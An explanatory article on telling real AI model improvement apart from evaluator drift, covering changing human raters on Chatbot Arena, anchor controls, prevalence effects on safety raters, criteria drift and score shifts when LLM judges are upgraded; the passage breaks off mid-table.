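# Telling Model Improvement from Evaluator Drift in AI Assessment over Time

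## What is evaluator drift, and why can a rising score not reveal it?

Evaluator drift is a change over time in the score that the same output would receive. The evaluator is everything that turns a model's output into a score: the human raters or judge model, their instructions, the scoring code and the answer key. If a model's essay earns 70 out of 100 in March and the same essay would earn 75 in September, the evaluator has drifted by 5 points.

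Drift is a problem because most statements about AI progress compare scores from different dates. If a developer reports that a new model scores 78 and its predecessor scored 70, the 8 points may reflect improvement. But the developer may also have hired different raters, adopted a newer judge, reworded the instructions or corrected the answer key between the two dates, and each of these can change a score even if the model is no better or worse. A more lenient evaluator can raise the score of a model that hasn't improved, while a stricter one can hide real progress or lead a team to look for a fault that its product doesn't have. This applies to safety scores, such as the share of dangerous requests that a model refuses, as much as to mathematics scores.

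### How an output becomes a score

On a multiple-choice test, a few lines of code compare the model's letter with the answer key. Essays, medical advice and refusals have no single right wording, so they need a reader, often a person but increasingly an LLM judge. An LLM judge is a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) that scores or compares the outputs of AI systems. It receives a prompt with the question, the output and a marking scheme, and writes a verdict. A small program called a parser extracts the number or letter from the verdict, and a further step averages the results over all the questions.

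Every link in this chain affects the result. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) includes among the links the selection of questions, the judge, its prompt and settings, the parser and the rule for combining several verdicts. In one of the paper's experiments, two judges debated before ruling, and the code recorded a vote for answer A whenever it could not read a first-round verdict. The logs did not include how often that happened, so nobody can tell without a rerun how much of the measured gain came from the debate.

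Between two dates, any of these parts can change:

| Part | What may change |
|---|---|
| Human raters | who they are, what they have grown used to, how closely they read |
| LLM judge | the developer picks another model, or a vendor updates the one behind the same name |
| Judge prompt or rater instructions | the marking scheme, the scale, the strictness of the wording |
| Scoring code | the parser, the treatment of missing verdicts, penalties, averaging |
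| Reference standard (the answer key, gold labels or expert verdicts that count as correct) | corrected answers, new labels, a revised policy on what is unsafe |
| Test items | new, dropped or reworded questions |
| The model itself | its version, its tools, the computing time it may spend on an answer |

New test items are separate from evaluator drift because they change what the model has to answer, not how an evaluator marks a given answer. The model that answers can also differ from the one being tested. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how prompts that Anthropic's safeguards flagged never reached the company's model Claude Fable 5. In Anthropic's own apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answered them instead. The programming interface, which most evaluators used, returned a refusal, and each evaluator had to choose between counting it as a failure and retrying the prompt on Opus 4.8.

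The set-up around a model can affect its score more than the choice of model does. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reported on the launch of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On the benchmark ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 99.9% with a powerful harness (the tools the model works with) and 63% with the standard one. Its published hallucination rate, a measure of how often it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and was back at 4.2% by the following evening. The previous model's rate changed at the same time, from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. Some of this is ordinary correction before and after a launch. OpenAI acknowledges part of the difficulty in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, which warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones because policies, graders and datasets change.

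### One equation with two unknowns

With the test questions held fixed, and random error left aside for the moment, a change in score is a sum:

change in score = change in quality + change in the evaluator

A single series of scores shows only the combined effect of changes in the model's quality and changes in the evaluator's leniency. A rise of 8 points could mean that the model improved by 8 points and the evaluator did not drift, that the model did not improve and the evaluator became 8 points more lenient, or that the model improved by 12 points and the evaluator became 4 points harsher. Adding test questions only measures the 8 more precisely. A longer series does not help either, because any history of scores is compatible with any history of quality if the evaluator's severity, meaning how high its bar is, changed by the right amounts. A jump in scores on the day the judge was replaced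 suggests drift, but only if the model did not also change that day, and a standard that shifts gradually produces no jump.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, describes this problem at a company that monitors its product with an LLM judge. The average score on a dashboard falls, an alarm goes off, and the engineers cannot tell whether the product got worse or a vendor quietly updated the judge. The same ambiguity arises when a score goes up. *GIM* (2026), a paper on a benchmark of that name, reports that switching to a different judge can add as much as 0.36 logits (units of log-odds) to a model's estimated ability. On a pass-or-fail question, that would raise a 50% chance of passing to 59%.

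The same problem arises outside AI. Campbell and Stanley's *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (1963) called it "instrumentation" and listed it among the threats to internal validity, which are explanations other than the treatment for an observed change. The book discusses it for a simple design in which a researcher observes a group, applies a treatment and observes the group again. If the spring in a scale stretches between two weighings, or essay graders shift their standards, the second observation differs whether or not the treatment worked. A comparison of AI scores over time has the same form, with a new model in place of the treatment.

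Related fields have their own names for evaluator drift. Psychologists who record behaviour by direct observation call it observer drift. Taplin and Reid, in *On Observer Reliability*, found that observers became much less reliable when training ended and data collection began. Organizational psychologists call it beta change, which *The Measurement and Control of Beta Change* describes as "scale recalibration by respondents".

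### The crossed comparison

For the essays, Campbell and Stanley suggested a remedy: shuffle the early and late ones together and have graders mark them without knowing which came first. One standard then applies to both sets. Where the old evaluator is still available, it can mark both sets too, and the result is a crossed comparison, with each model's outputs under each judge. Here are the 70 and the 78 again, with invented numbers in the other two cells:

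| | Old judge | New judge | Effect of the judge change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model's outputs | 70 | 75 | +5 |
| New model's outputs | 71 | 78 | +7 |
| Gain of the new model | +1 | +3 | |

The published series runs along the diagonal, from 70 to 78, and most of that 8-point rise comes from the judge. The judge's exact share depends on which change is counted first, and neither order is more justified. If the model changes first, the model accounts for 1 point and the judge for 7. If the judge changes first, the judge accounts for 5 points and the model for 3.

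They disagree because the new judge raises the new model's scores more than the old model's. For each output, let *d* be the new judge's score minus the old judge's score. The average of *d* is 5 over the old model's outputs and 7 over the new model's. This difference of 2 is also the difference between the gain measured by the new judge (78 − 75 = 3) and the gain measured by the old judge (71 − 70 = 1). The split is therefore unique only if *d* has the same average on both sets of outputs, which is guaranteed beforehand only if the new judge shifts every output's score by the same amount. Statisticians call the 2-point difference an interaction. Dividing it equally credits the model with 2 points and the judge with 6, but that is a convention and adds no information.

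Arithmetic also cannot settle which gain is right. The 3 is closer to the truth if the old judge could not distinguish good answers from excellent ones, but the 1 is closer if the new judge favours the new model's style, perhaps because the two share training data. Deciding between them requires evidence from outside the table, such as expert verdicts on a sample of the same outputs. Still, the table shows that the gain is far below 8 under either judge.

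A change in the evaluator does not necessarily shift all scores equally. When Li gave one LLM judge a stricter prompt, its helpfulness scores fell by 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, while its verbosity scores rose by 0.03. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) compared two versions of Google's Gemma model as judges of research proposals and found that which version was harsher depended on the proposal's quality.

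OpenAI has published figures that form a real crossed table, with two scoring rules instead of two judges. HealthBench is a test of health advice that awards points for meeting listed criteria, and a longer answer has more chances to meet them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) therefore gives scores with and without a length adjustment that subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000.

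| | Unadjusted | Length-adjusted | Effect of the rule change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.1 | 57.7 | −5.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.2 | 50.9 | −13.3 |
| Gain of GPT-5.1 | +1.1 | −6.8 | |

Whether GPT-5.1 scores higher or lower than GPT-5 depends on whether the scoring rule penalizes length. GPT-5.1's answers averaged 4,222 characters and GPT-5's 2,904. At the penalty rate, those 1,318 extra characters lower GPT-5.1's score by 7.9 points relative to GPT-5's, which is the entire difference between the adjusted and unadjusted gains. A reader who saw only the unadjusted score for GPT-5 and the adjusted score for GPT-5.1 would have concluded that OpenAI's model had lost 12.2 points.

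Often one cell of the grid, the old evaluator's score for the new outputs, cannot be filled. An old judge model can score new outputs as long as somebody keeps it running, but nobody can send new outputs back to the human raters of two years ago. Today's evaluator can rescore stored old outputs, which gives the 75 and the split into 5 and 3, but this cannot show whether the 5 also holds for the new outputs. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025) had this limitation. In two rounds, 63 researchers rated AI-generated research ideas and one unchanged human-written idea. The second batch of AI ideas seemed better than the first, but the rating of the unchanged idea also rose, by 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and correcting for that drift removed the apparent gain. Because the 0.44 is not statistically significant, the study gives more reason to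 doubt the improvement than to believe in the drift. With models as judges, the full grid is feasible even on a large scale. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) crosses 42 AI systems with nine judges, including a legacy judge of the kind typically used in earlier published work.

### Noise, constant bias and changing bias

Two scores for the same output can differ without any drift, because people and models both give somewhat different marks on a second reading. This random variation is called noise. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that when the same LLM judge was asked repeatedly which of two answers was better, it often gave opposite verdicts, including on questions where its separate marks for the two answers hardly differed. In Zhang and colleagues' study of scientists, one person's rating of an idea had to change by about 4.4 points out of 10 before noise became an unlikely explanation.

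Averaging over many outputs shrinks noise, because noise has no preferred direction, but it doesn't remove drift. To tell them apart, an evaluation team can rescore the same outputs several times on one date to measure the spread due to noise, then rescore them months later to see whether the average has moved by more than that spread would explain.

Small differences in a crossed table can also be noise. Suppose the scores in the invented example are pass rates on 400 questions. Of the old model's outputs, the new judge passes 8% that the old judge failed and fails 3% that the old judge passed, which gives the 5-point shift. Of the new model's outputs, the figures are 10% and 3%, which gives the 7-point shift. If the two sets of reversals are independent, the standard error of the difference between the shifts is about 2.4 points, so the 2-point interaction could easily be due to chance.

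A bias is an error with a direction, and repeating the judgment does not remove it. When Yang and colleagues took a majority vote over five answers from one small judge, its accuracy rose from 46.3% to only 48.2%, because the judge tended to repeat its mistakes. If a bias stays constant, it cancels out when scores are compared over time. A judge that gives every answer 4 points too many would turn true scores of 70 and 78 into 74 and 82, leaving the 8-point difference unchanged. The same bias could still lift a model over a fixed pass mark that its true score would miss.

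The bias stops cancelling when its size depends on some feature of the outputs and newer models have more of that feature. For example, an unchanged judge that adds 1 point for every 500 characters would give a new model 3 extra points for writing 1,500 more characters than the old one, even if its answers were no better. This is not evaluator drift, since the same output would still receive the same score. Freezing the evaluator removes drift but not this kind of bias, and rescoring the old outputs would not expose the bias because their scores would not change.

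### Absolute scores and pairwise comparisons

An evaluator can give an absolute score, marking each output against a scale or a pass mark, or make a pairwise comparison, choosing the better of two outputs. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) model the difference in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*. A voter sees two answers of quality *a* and *b* and has a threshold *r*, the minimum quality the voter accepts. The voter picks the better answer if it reaches *r* and rejects both if it doesn't. With answers of quality 6 and 7, raising *r* from 5 to 8 turns a choice into a rejection, although 7 is still better than 6. A change in the threshold should therefore affect absolute verdicts far more than preferences, and in their data on human voters, absolute verdicts on unchanged models did grow harsher.

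Pairwise results, however, don't measure a model's absolute quality. A model can win 60% of its comparisons because it is good or because its rivals are poor, and its win rate falls when the rivals improve. Pairwise comparison also protects only against evaluator changes that affect both answers alike, so an evaluator that starts to give more weight to tone or length can reverse a preference. According to *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), pairwise judging agrees better with humans, because each answer gives context for the other, but it is more prone to bias toward superficial traits such as verbosity. In the experiments in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), distractor features, which appeal to an LLM judge without making an answer better, flipped about 35% of pairwise preferences and only 9% of absolute scores.

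## Do people judge the same AI output differently as time passes?

Chen and colleagues found that voters on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare the answers of two AI models, became steadily harder to satisfy between May 2023 and August 2024. They analyzed more than 1.2 million votes on models that did not change, but the answers still varied because every visitor asks something new. Zhang and colleagues kept the text constant but had only 63 raters.

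### More rejections of unchanged models

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a prompt, sees answers from two models side by side and presses one of four buttons: left is better, right is better, tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so voters cannot go by reputation. Choosing the better answer is a relative judgment, whereas "both are bad" is absolute.

LMSYS, the organization that ran the site, published a log of about 1.8 million votes. Chen and colleagues kept the 1,260,967 votes in which both models were frozen, meaning their version could not change. A frozen model was either a dated snapshot from a vendor, such as gpt-4-0314, or a model whose weights anyone can download. They excluded 23 names, such as gemini-pro, that a vendor could reassign to a newer model.

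A simple monthly average of these votes would mislead, because the mix of models kept changing. The analysis therefore gives each pair of models its own baseline, which statisticians call a pair fixed effect:

chance of a "both are bad" vote = baseline of the pair + β × months since May 2023

If voters often reject a pair of weak models, that high rejection rate is part of the pair's baseline and doesn't affect β. β reflects only changes over time in the verdicts on the same pair. Few pairs stayed on the site for the whole period, and the typical vote came from a pair that voters judged over about two months. The long trend therefore combines many short, overlapping stretches from 2,231 pairs.

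The estimate of β was 1.71 percentage points a month, with a standard error of 0.18, while the average rejection rate was 17.1%. For 2024 alone, when voters cast 92% of the votes, the estimate was 1.91 points. The raw votes show the same pattern. Fourteen pairs received at least 50 votes in mid-2023 and at least 50 in 2024, and the share of "both are bad" votes rose for all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average.

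The site's overall figures did not show any of this, because better models lowered the share of "both are bad" votes while harsher judgments raised it by about as much. Across all votes, that share was 19.4% in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. Over the same period, models improved enough that a typical August 2024 model would be expected to score about 78% against a typical May 2023 model. Someone who tracked only the raw rejection rate would have concluded that AI answers had not become more acceptable.

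### Preferences held steady

Over seven and a half months in 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points, but when voters did pick a winner, they chose the stronger model as often as before. Chen and colleagues defined the stronger model with a Bradley–Terry rating, which infers each competitor's strength from its wins and losses against all the others. The stronger model won about two thirds of the votes with a winner, and that share had a trend of 0.00 points a month. The margin of error allows a change of at most about 2 points in either direction over the whole period.

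This is the best available evidence that people's relative judgments of AI are steadier than their absolute ones. It is unlikely that voters had simply become careless, because that would have pulled the stronger model's share of votes towards one half.

This evidence has some gaps, though. The stronger model's share fell during 2023, at one point to 9.4 points below its May level, although few people voted in those months and only on a small set of early models. Opposite changes in individual pairs can also cancel out in a pooled share. Higher standards also change which comparisons produce a winner. If voters now reject both answers to most hard questions, the remaining choices come mostly from easier ones, so a constant share does not prove that preferences on any given question stayed the same.

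A ranking built from preferences was therefore a safer way to compare models in 2024 than the percentage of acceptable answers, which would have made an unchanged model look worse every month.

### Did the voters change, or the things around them?

The models were fixed, but the voters wrote their own prompts, the vendors decided how to run the models, and LMSYS kept editing the site. Any of these could have produced more rejections even if no one's standards had changed. To test for this, Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis 28 ways. The rejection rate rose every time, by between 0.97 and 2.61 points a month.

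| Votes included, or adjustment made | Rise in "both are bad" (points a month) |
|---|---|
| All votes on frozen pairs | 1.71 |
| Adjusted for the prompt's language, type and difficulty | 1.63 |
| Easy English prompts without follow-up questions | 1.30 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic snapshots only | 1.41 |
| Open-weight models only | 2.12 |
| Only models whose answers kept a stable length | 1.16 |
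| Within periods between major changes to the voting page | 2.61 |
| Within periods between any changes to the voting page | 1.03 |
| Final week (7–14 August 2024) left out | 1.56 |

**Prompts.** People may have asked harder questions as they learned what AI could do. The log has no prompt text, but it includes each prompt's language and a difficulty tag, which one LLM assigned using the same written criteria throughout. Adjusting for language and difficulty hardly changes the rise. Using a method by the economist Emily Oster, the researchers calculated that unrecorded features of the prompts would have to matter 36 times as much as the recorded ones to account for the whole rise. That figure depends on how much of the variation in votes the prompts could in principle explain. Under a less favourable assumption, a rise of about 1 point a month remains if unrecorded features matter as much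 as recorded ones. The most direct check would compare votes on identical prompts. The log marks some prompts as frequently recurring, and the rise among them was 1.61 points, but there were too few votes to rule out no rise at all.

A vendor can run a fixed version of a model with new hidden instructions or a new length limit. Such changes would often alter how much the model writes, so the researchers looked for trends in answer length. Only eight of the 40 models they checked passed their stability test. After adjustment for the opponent and prompt length, the answers of llama-3-70b-instruct grew by 5.9% a month and those of gpt-4-0125-preview shrank by 4%. The prompts or the serving therefore probably changed for many of these supposedly unchanged models. The rise persists among the stable models, but it is smaller and based on only 42,103 votes.

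LMSYS publishes its website's code, so the researchers could date 56 changes to the voting page, eleven of them major. The rejection rate rose or fell by an average of 1.6 points around the major changes, and by just as much around 36 dates with no major change.

In the last week of the log, daily votes rose from about 5,800 to 7,500, and rejections of frozen pairs jumped by 8.7 points. Habits rarely change that quickly, so a different group of voters may have arrived. The log covers only two weeks of August 2024, so the surge also inflates the study's most striking figure, which puts rejections of the same pairs 17.8 points higher that month than in May 2023. The overall trend doesn't depend on the surge.

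Together, the checks make it unlikely that prompts, serving or the website explain the whole rise, but they also make its size uncertain. A cautious reader might use 1 point a month, roughly the estimate under the strictest checks, instead of 1.7.

### The same voters, and new ones

Ratings of an unchanged product often fall because enthusiasts buy early and more critical customers follow. A similar change in who votes can't fully explain the rise in rejections on Arena, because the rise persists when each voter is compared only with their own earlier votes. Among 24,508 voters whose votes spanned at least a month, rejections of the same pairs rose by 1.90 points a month. A stricter comparison, of the same voter's verdicts on the same pair more than a month apart, gives 2.30 points, although from only 11,642 votes.

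Newcomers were harsher too. Chen and colleagues looked only at each voter's first recorded vote and found that the chance of a rejection rose by 1.25 points for each month later that a voter arrived. These voters had no earlier recorded votes on Arena that could have made them harsher, so they seem to have arrived with a higher standard. Later arrivals may also have been a different kind of person.

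A "voter" here is a network address. A family, an office or a university may share one, and one person may use several. So some comparisons of a voter with themselves compare different people, which weakens the conclusion about individuals more than it weakens the overall trend.

### Removing a drift that all models share

A company that watched only its own frozen model on Arena would have thought that the model was deteriorating. Of the eighteen frozen models with at least 10,000 votes over four months or more, seventeen had a significant rise in "both are bad" on their own pairs, and the average over all eighteen was 1.40 points a month. Chen and colleagues then corrected each model's trend with votes on other models:

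1. Set aside every pair that includes the model.
2. From the remaining frozen pairs, estimate how far each calendar month raised or lowered the rejection rate. These are the month effects.
3. Subtract each month's effect from the verdicts on the model's own pairs.
4. Estimate the trend that remains.

Suppose a model's rejection rate rose from 15% in January to 24% in June, while the month effects estimated from other models' pairs rose by 8 points. The corrected rate for June is 16%, which leaves 1 point of the 9-point rise that could reflect a decline in the model. In the real data, the correction cut the average trend from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. After the correction, three of the eighteen models still had a significant rise and one had a significant fall. Step 1 removes the model's own votes, so the correction could not have reduced the trend merely by fitting them.

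Subtracting the same number of points from every model makes sense only if the drift affects good and bad models about equally. On Arena it did, with a rise of 1.63 points a month for the weakest third of pairs and 1.75 for the strongest third. Elsewhere, a team would have to check this, because a model that nearly always satisfies people would get few extra rejections, at least at first.

The method corrects for a change shared by all models without identifying its cause. The month effects include the effects of harder prompts and website changes as well as stricter voters, so a successful correction is not evidence that the voters were responsible. The method would also remove the effect of a real fault that affected every model at once.

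Arena had frozen models in its pool by accident, and other platforms could keep some deliberately. Anchor responses, stored outputs that people score again later, would be an even stricter reference because they hold the question constant as well as the model. Chen and colleagues recommend publishing the corrected figure next to the raw one. If people now need more from AI than they did in 2023, their dissatisfaction is real, and the corrected figure excludes it.

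### One unchanged idea as a control

In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the unchanged human-written idea was an anchor response. Each scientist rated it in both rounds, along with six AI-generated ideas. Nobody told the scientists that the idea was repeated, and all seven ideas had the same format and came in random order. The rounds were usually about three weeks apart.

Between the rounds, the researchers tried to improve their system by adjusting an LLM that scores ideas to agree better with the first-round ratings. They then used it to pick six ideas for each scientist from the same pool of 100. The picks in the second round scored 0.29 points higher, which is less than the 0.44 points that the unchanged idea gained. Without the unchanged idea for comparison, the higher scores would have suggested that the adjustment worked.

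The standard way to use such a control is called difference-in-differences. It subtracts the control's change from the change of interest:

corrected gain = (AI ideas in round 2 − AI ideas in round 1) − (control in round 2 − control in round 1)

With the rounded figures, this is 0.29 − 0.44 = −0.15, so the apparent gain disappears. The method assumes that if the AI ideas had not improved, their ratings would have changed by as much as the control's. It fails if the scientists became more lenient towards human-written ideas than towards AI-generated ones. The crossed table had the same problem, since the new judge raised one model's scores by 5 points and the other's by 7.

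Both estimates are uncertain. The control's rise has a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 1.01, and it was statistically significant under only one of the eight methods the researchers tried for handling outliers. The corrected gain has an interval from −0.77 to 0.45, which includes both zero and the raw gain of 0.29, so there may have been no real gain, or the entire raw gain could be real.

Most of the uncertainty seems to come from having only one control per scientist. The margin of error on the control's change is about 0.57 points, almost as large as the 0.61-point margin on the corrected gain. Using several unchanged ideas per scientist as controls would have narrowed it, but would also have lengthened a survey that already took 20 to 30 minutes.

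The study also contains some accidental controls. On average, 2.78 of the six AI ideas were the same in both rounds, because the old and new scoring rules both picked them. Without these repeats, the raw gain was 0.57 points and the corrected gain was 0.12, which was still not significant. A rough calculation from these averages implies that the repeated ideas' ratings hardly changed. If the researchers had used those ideas as the control, most of the 0.57-point gain would have remained. In a separate check, 24 people rated seven unchanged ideas twice, and their ratings rose by 0.13 points, which could also be chance. Perhaps the scientists grew more generous towards the human-written idea in particular, or perhaps its 0.44-point rise was mostly noise.

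The scientists' priorities, at least, seem to have stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues estimated how much weight each of eight qualities, such as originality and clarity, had in the overall rating, and found no significant change between rounds. This resembles the Arena result, where voters' preferences stayed steady in 2024 while their standards rose.

Arena's voters became harsher, while the scientists became more lenient, if they changed at all. Chen and colleagues mention an online labour market where average feedback rose sharply without a matching rise in quality. A team therefore cannot assume it knows even the direction of its evaluators' drift without measuring it.

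### Adaptation to better models

Chen and colleagues favour an explanation from the psychologist Harry Helson, who argued in 1964 that people judge a thing against a reference level formed from everything of its kind they have experienced. Someone who has spent months with better models has a higher reference level, so an answer that pleased them in 2023 now disappoints them. If this explanation is right, an unchanged model should lose approval fastest when its competitors improve fastest.

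Arena's data fit this in two ways. Individual voters became harsher, and newcomers, who could have used better AI elsewhere, were harsher from the start. The researchers also checked whether the effect is immediate, with one excellent answer making the next look poor. This check was close to an experiment because the site chooses which models a voter sees. Seeing a strong model in one comparison did not make voters harsher in the next and, if anything, made them very slightly milder. If adaptation is the cause, it must build up slowly.

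But nobody recorded which other AI systems the voters used. The average strength of the models on Arena rose almost linearly over time (correlation 0.99), so anything else that grew steadily over those months would fit the data equally well. A proper test would give some people strong AI and others weak AI for a while, then ask both groups to rate the same saved answers. Chen and colleagues propose this experiment but have not run it. Their log stops in August 2024, so it can't show whether standards kept rising at that pace afterward.

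### Closer scrutiny

Voters may also have become better at noticing faults. For example, a voter may always have rejected answers when they noticed invented facts, but used to miss most of them. As they learn to spot invented facts, they reject more answers even though their standards have not changed. Researchers can't tell from a "both are bad" vote alone whether the voter has become stricter or better at noticing faults.

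People's judgments change with practice. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) compared how annotators described attempts at social influence as they gained experience. The annotators broadened 44% of their descriptions of the likely consequences, and they more often became cautious about an outcome than definite. On the whole, they refined their answers without changing their concepts. They were not grading AI output, but a voter who reads answers more carefully over time might change similarly.

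The distinction affects what to do about old scores. If voters' standards rose, the 2023 scores were right by the standard of 2023, and re-anchoring makes them comparable with later ones. If voters learned to see errors that had always been there, the early scores were too generous and the later ones are closer to the truth. Chen and colleagues suggest distinguishing the two by planting known errors in answers and checking whether people catch more of them than before, which would show that their scrutiny has increased.

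### When the thing to be found becomes rare

The problem takes a particular form in safety evaluation, which aims to make harmful outputs rare. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed that rarity can change what people count as an instance of a category. They showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For one group, half the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout. For the other, that share fell from 50% to 6% after the first 200 dots. The second group began to call dots blue that it had earlier called not blue, while the first group answered the same way at the end as at the start.

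In further experiments, the effect persisted when the researchers warned people that blue dots would become rarer, and when the change was sudden. Offering money for consistent answers weakened the effect but did not remove it. When blue dots became more common, the effect reversed, and people called fewer shades blue. People's categories also widened when they judged whether faces were threatening and whether to reject research proposals on ethical grounds. As clearly unethical proposals became rare, people began to reject ambiguous ones.

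If safety raters behave like this, they will understate progress. Suppose a batch of 1,000 outputs contains 200 clearly harmful ones and 100 borderline ones, and raters flag all the harmful ones and 30 of the borderline ones. The reported rate is 23%. A better model then produces 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are clearly harmful and 100 are borderline. The rate would be 5% by the old standard, but if the raters now flag 60 of the borderline outputs, they report 8%.

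A later experiment complicates this prediction. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the dot task with and without feedback after every answer on whether it was right. When blue dots became rare, people widened their idea of blue if they got no feedback, but narrowed it if they did, even missing some dots that were plainly blue. A second experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes gave similar results, except that people who had just done the task with feedback did not widen the category afterwards.

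The researchers suggest that people without feedback notice that they are answering "yes" less often, suspect that they have become too strict, and compensate. People with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are false alarms and become more reluctant to say "yes". In the invented safety example, such raters might miss 4 of the 20 harmful outputs and flag only 10 borderline ones. They would then report 2.6% instead of the 5% they would have reported under the old standard, which would exaggerate the progress.

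The direction of the error could therefore depend on how a company manages its raters. Lyu and colleagues propose slipping cases with known answers into the workload and giving raters immediate feedback on those cases. They caution that nobody knows how such occasional feedback affects raters' standards.

Researchers still disagree about how general the widening is. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (2025), Albrecht and Spektor tested whether a simple neural network that learns from sequences shows it too. The network did the opposite and favoured the category that had become more common. They also cite research in which the widening appeared in people's judgments of women's body size but not of men's, and work by Levari in which the effect shrank or vanished when the rare category came to include more extreme examples. If the same applies to AI outputs, raters who still see an occasional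 very dangerous output might hold their standard better than raters who see only mild ones.

*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) reports a survey in which people who had witnessed toxic content online had 0.78 times the odds of rating a new comment as toxic, compared with people who had not. This fits the idea that exposure to worse material makes people more lenient. However, people who had been targets of toxic content had 1.48 times the odds. These are correlations, and respondents reported their experiences only after rating the comments.

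The experiments on rarity used dots, faces, shapes and written proposals, not AI output. A small check with real text did not clearly support the rarity account. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), annotators marked annoying sentences in research papers. One marked about 17% in the first half of the work and 18% in the second, despite feeling increasingly annoyed. Another marked more in the second batch, although the account predicted fewer.

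On Arena, the overall share of "both are bad" votes stayed nearly constant, as one would expect if voters unconsciously kept their rejection rate steady while bad answers became rarer. But the newcomers were harsher on their first recorded vote, before they had any record on the site to balance. This mechanism therefore cannot explain the whole rise in harshness unless people had already changed their idea of a bad answer while using AI elsewhere.

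### Criteria that change during grading

People can also change the criteria they grade by. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named this "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?*, after watching nine software practitioners grade an LLM's output. The LLM had to pick out well-known people and organizations from tweets and describe each in a sentence. The practitioners graded its answers thumbs up or down while building automatic checks meant to reproduce their judgment.

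Most participants revised their criteria as they graded. Some added a criterion when they saw a kind of error they hadn't anticipated, and others reinterpreted an existing one. Two participants at first rejected any answer that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to accept answers made up mostly of proper nouns. Such an answer would now pass even if they had rejected it a few minutes earlier. One participant sometimes gave a bad grade to an answer that seemed fine, just to stay consistent with earlier grades.

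Researchers have observed this effect in judgments of AI output more directly than the other explanations discussed here, but the study was small, lasted about an hour per person, and did not measure how far the changes would move a model's score. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) also reports drift among people who graded chatbot answers over three rounds. They tended to merge separate criteria into a few overall impressions and relied on surface cues such as length. However, the task also changed between rounds, so the drift cannot be attributed to the graders alone.

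Criteria drift can distort a comparison of models more than a change in severity can, because graders who start to care about something new, such as whether an answer cites sources, may reverse their preferences.

Evaluator drift is also likely to occur just when a model changes. Shankar and colleagues argue that people form their criteria partly in response to the outputs they see, so a new model with new kinds of mistakes can lead graders to new criteria. The graders may well be right to revise their criteria, since many faults are hard to foresee. But to compare the new model with the old one, they have to regrade the old model's outputs by the revised criteria.

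## What happens to scores when an LLM judge is replaced?

Regrading old outputs is slow and expensive with people but cheap with an LLM judge. Researchers can give the same outputs to an old and a new version of a judge and measure how the switch alone changes the scores. Zhang and Yang did this with three pairs of open-weight models. Two pairs were minor updates of the same size, from Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 and from Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2. The third, from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4, moved to a new generation and a slightly larger model.

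The judges scored 348 research proposals based on machine-learning papers submitted to conferences between 2022 and 2026. Human reviewers had already rated the soundness of each one and identified its weaknesses. Forty-eight proposals served as anchors: 12 clean, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary. The other 300 formed the pool, which represents the material a judge would see in normal use. Both versions of the judge received the same prompt and settings, and the researchers fixed their plan for each stage before generating any of that stage's scores.

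Researchers wanted to test the common belief that newer LLM judges are stricter. If that were true, a team could at least predict the direction of the error when it upgrades its judge.

### Three ways a judge can change

Zhang and Yang describe a judge with a formula:

score = g(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b)

Each *z* is the judge's assessment of one criterion, such as soundness or novelty, and each *w* is that criterion's weight. The offset *b* raises or lowers the total by the same amount for every output. The function *g* turns the total into a mark on the scale, and a higher total always gets a higher mark, if only slightly.

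If only the offset changes, the new judge differs from the old one only in severity. Every total rises or falls by the same amount, and the ranking of outputs stays the same.

If the relative weights change, the order of the outputs changes too. Suppose the old judge weights soundness and novelty equally, while the new judge gives soundness 80% of the weight:

| Proposal | Soundness | Novelty | Old score | New score |
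|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 6.0 | 7.2 |
| B | 5 | 8 | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

The proposal that scored highest under the old judge scores lowest under the new one. The average barely changed, from 6.2 to 6.3, so someone who watched only the average would miss this.

If *g* becomes almost flat, the judge gives nearly all outputs the same score, even though its assessments of them may still differ.

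Nobody can observe the *z* values directly, so researchers can tell from the scores which kind of change occurred but not which weights changed. The formula also assumes that both versions of the judge assess an output's soundness or novelty identically, which is doubtful. Zhang and Yang had another LLM compare the written justifications for proposals whose score had changed by at least a point. The two versions made substantively the same assessment in 46% of these cases for Qwen, 19% for Gemma and 16% for Mistral. Nobody checked that LLM's comparisons against human readers' judgments, but they suggest that new versions often find different faults, as well as weighing the same faults differently.

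### Newer did not mean stricter

The three upgrades had quite different effects:

| | Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | Gemma 3 → 4 | Mistral 3.1 → 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift on the anchors | 0.31 more lenient | 0.30 stricter | 0.65 more lenient |
| Shift on the pool | 0.33 more lenient | 0.11 stricter (may be chance) | 0.45 more lenient |
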